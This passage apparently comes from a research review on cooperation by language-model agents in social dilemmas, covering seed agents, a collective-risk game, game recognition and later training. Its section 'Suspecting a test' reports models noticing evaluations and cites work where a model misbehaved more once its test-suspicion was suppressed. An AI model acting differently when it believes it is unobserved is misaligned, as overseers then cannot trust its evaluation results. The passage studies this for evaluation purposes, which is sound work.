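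The story made a large difference. After the removal, cooperation remained almost complete in the stories about a pandemic and AI safety, but fell steeply in the election story and in the abstract version with only colours and points. Hsing and colleagues suggest that a story about a common danger lets unmodified models reconstruct the arguments for cooperating. That is plausible, but the story is still in the prompt after the seeds have gone, and it may be persuasive enough without them. In a preliminary comparison, unmodified Qwen models earned 138 of 150 possible points in the pandemic story with no seeds at all. The AI safety story is better evidence of persistence, since the same models scored −42 there. (These scores are only a rough guide, because the models also did very well in the abstract version, where cooperation later collapsed.)

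The other difficulty is that the results of past rounds stay in the prompt. After the removal, all five members are unmodified models reading a history in which their team cooperated, and they may simply continue the pattern. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from an internalised norm, and they propose testing the former teammates in a fresh game.

Because the models' weights are fixed, former teammates should cooperate as often as models that have never played with a seed if nothing from the old game is in the prompt. A fresh game would therefore be informative only if the agents kept notes. An easier control would be to give an unmodified team a made-up history of cooperation. If that team also cooperated 82.5% of the time, the history alone would be enough to explain the result.

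### Cooperation when there is nothing to protect

Some models keep cooperating even when the reason for it is gone. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game about preventing a shared disaster in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose everything with probability p.

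An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. If everyone contributes that much, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability of disaster. Contributing is better for the group only when p is above 1/2. At p = 0, there is no disaster to prevent, so any contribution is wasted.

Each of five models played this game with copies of itself. The original prompt called the pot a "climate account" and the game a collective-risk social dilemma, and said that the group "must" reach the target. A neutral version removed these phrases. A third version kept the neutral wording but told the players that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units each player contributed over the whole game.

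| Model | Original prompt, p = 0 | Neutral wording, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0.1 | Own payoff only, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

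With the original prompt, every model except Grok contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. A player who strongly dislikes risk might do this even when a disaster is unlikely, but no attitude to risk explains contributing when the risk is zero. The models may have treated the target as an instruction, since the original prompt didn't say what the players wanted. Claude and Gemini stopped almost all contributions at zero risk once the prompt included one sentence about their own payoff. Both still contributed their full share at 10% risk, so the added sentence didn't make them weigh the size of the risk.

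When asked in separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy earned more on average. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions barely changed.

The study's title slightly overstates the result, because the models did adapt to their partners. When they played with scripted partners who always contributed the same amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. Grok contributed another 16 units on average after very generous partners had already secured the target. (The prompt didn't show the running total, so this may partly be an arithmetic problem.)

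One unreliable member can cause a group of otherwise reliable cooperators to fail. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups of six Gemini players always reached it, but groups of Gemini players with one Qwen player did so in only 11 of 30 games.

When the model keeps cooperating in this game after cooperation no longer serves a purpose, it seems to be following a default, probably based on splitting a target equally, rather than showing a firm disposition to cooperate. Such a default can be useful when the target is worth reaching, but it isn't evidence that the model cares about the other players.

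### Recognising the game

Models' training text includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including how rational and nice players act. If a model cooperates because it recognises the game, it may stop cooperating when the same incentives appear in an ordinary negotiation.

There is good evidence that models often recognise experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that newer models do so more often, and cites work by Barrie and Törnberg in which models frequently identified coordination games as experimental tasks. People have a similar problem. In one earlier study, economics students were more likely than others to choose the textbook equilibrium.

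Hiding the game's name may not help much. In Huynh and colleagues' neutral version, most models contributed about as much as before, so they didn't need the name, but they may still have recognised the game from its rules. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often named tic-tac-toe or Nim in their reasoning even though the researchers had disguised the games. Those games aren't social dilemmas, but there is no obvious reason a prisoner's dilemma would be harder to recognise.

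Recognition matters less if the model still responds to the payoffs. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested this with a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. They found signs that Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were matching familiar patterns without a coherent understanding of the game. Newer models with built-in reasoning (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) almost always cooperated. This is encouraging, although the two generations differ in much more than reasoning. Results from the older models may therefore be a poor guide to how well current ones understand a game.

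Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their tournaments were reasoning rather than repeating memorised strategies. They point out that the models faced unfamiliar situations, played in different styles, and changed their explanations as an opponent's pattern became clear. The last point is the strongest. The different styles are weak evidence, because two models could have memorised different strategies.

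A simple precaution in training is to give models a new payoff matrix at every step, so that remembering old answers is useless. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes this method.

### Suspecting a test

A model might also cooperate because it thinks researchers are watching. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) measured how often models mentioned that an interaction was a test or a simulation. GLM 5.3, an open model, did so in 19% of responses in the basic setting, 27% when its actions were public, and 46% when told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 4%, 5% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in only 4 of 400 responses.

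In the last setting, the prompt told the models that they were in an evaluation, and most responses still didn't mention it. So when a model doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one. The figures for Claude and GPT may also be low because researchers could see less of their reasoning than of GLM's, which was available in full. These figures measure only how often the models mentioned a test, so they don't show whether suspicion made any model more cooperative.

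Outside social dilemmas, a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal processing to make it voice less of this suspicion. The altered model misbehaved more often in some scenarios that tempted it to do so.

The nearest evidence from economic games is a 2024 study, described in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which found that models gave more in dictator and ultimatum games when told that a third party would observe their choices. Nobody can reward or punish the giver in the dictator game, so the models were presumably responding to being observed. The public groups in Hu and colleagues' experiment are harder to interpret, because the observers were other players, and a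 selfish player has reason to keep them contributing.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether models trained to cooperate behave differently when they think they are being tested. An experiment could present the same dilemma with three prompts: one describing a test, one describing real use, and one mentioning neither. If a trained model cooperated much less when it believed the situation was real, its test results would be a poor guide to how it behaves for customers.

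### What later training might undo

Companies usually keep training a model after any one intervention. Teaching it to write better code, follow instructions more closely or handle customer complaints could weaken a cooperative disposition. Hsing, Lu, Tennant, Piche and their colleagues trained models to cooperate or to follow moral rewards, but none of them then trained those models on an unrelated task and tested them again. Direct evidence on whether cooperation survives later training therefore also seems to be missing.

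Further training can change cooperation quickly when it is designed to. Lu and colleagues needed only 400 examples to stop GPT-4o from returning cooperation, and Tennant and colleagues made selfish models more cooperative by switching to a moral reward. Ordinary training isn't designed to change cooperation, so its effect could be much smaller.

Liu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on ordinary training. They compared seven open model families at three stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven kinds of dilemma for 200 rounds, with access to either the last two or the last forty rounds.

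The models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, which Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. Averaged over six of the games, the drop was about 1 percentage point for the base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the further training. With forty rounds visible, the fine-tuned versions also cooperated less overall than the base models. In a donation game where a player pays to help two others, cooperation at the most favourable payoffs was 54% for the base models, 16% after supervised fine-tuning and 12% after the further training.

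The base models may not have had a cooperative disposition for training to destroy. They cooperated in 53 to 54% of decisions in the donation game at all four payoff levels, as expected if many of them were choosing almost at random. Training may have taught them to play deliberately, and their deliberate play happened to be more selfish. None of these models had first been trained to cooperate.

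A short test can miss the effects of later training. In the public goods game, models with preference or reward training contributed 9 points more than the supervised versions in a single round, but about 1 point less over 200 rounds. In one model family with seven training stages, a later stage meant to improve instruction-following raised average cooperation in both single and repeated games. But the resulting model's cooperation still fell more than the base model's when it could see a longer history.

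The missing experiment would require fairly few resources. Researchers could take an existing seed agent, train it on a few thousand ordinary programming or customer-service examples, and repeat the Red-Black games. They would also need to give an unmodified model the same extra training, since that training might change cooperation by itself.
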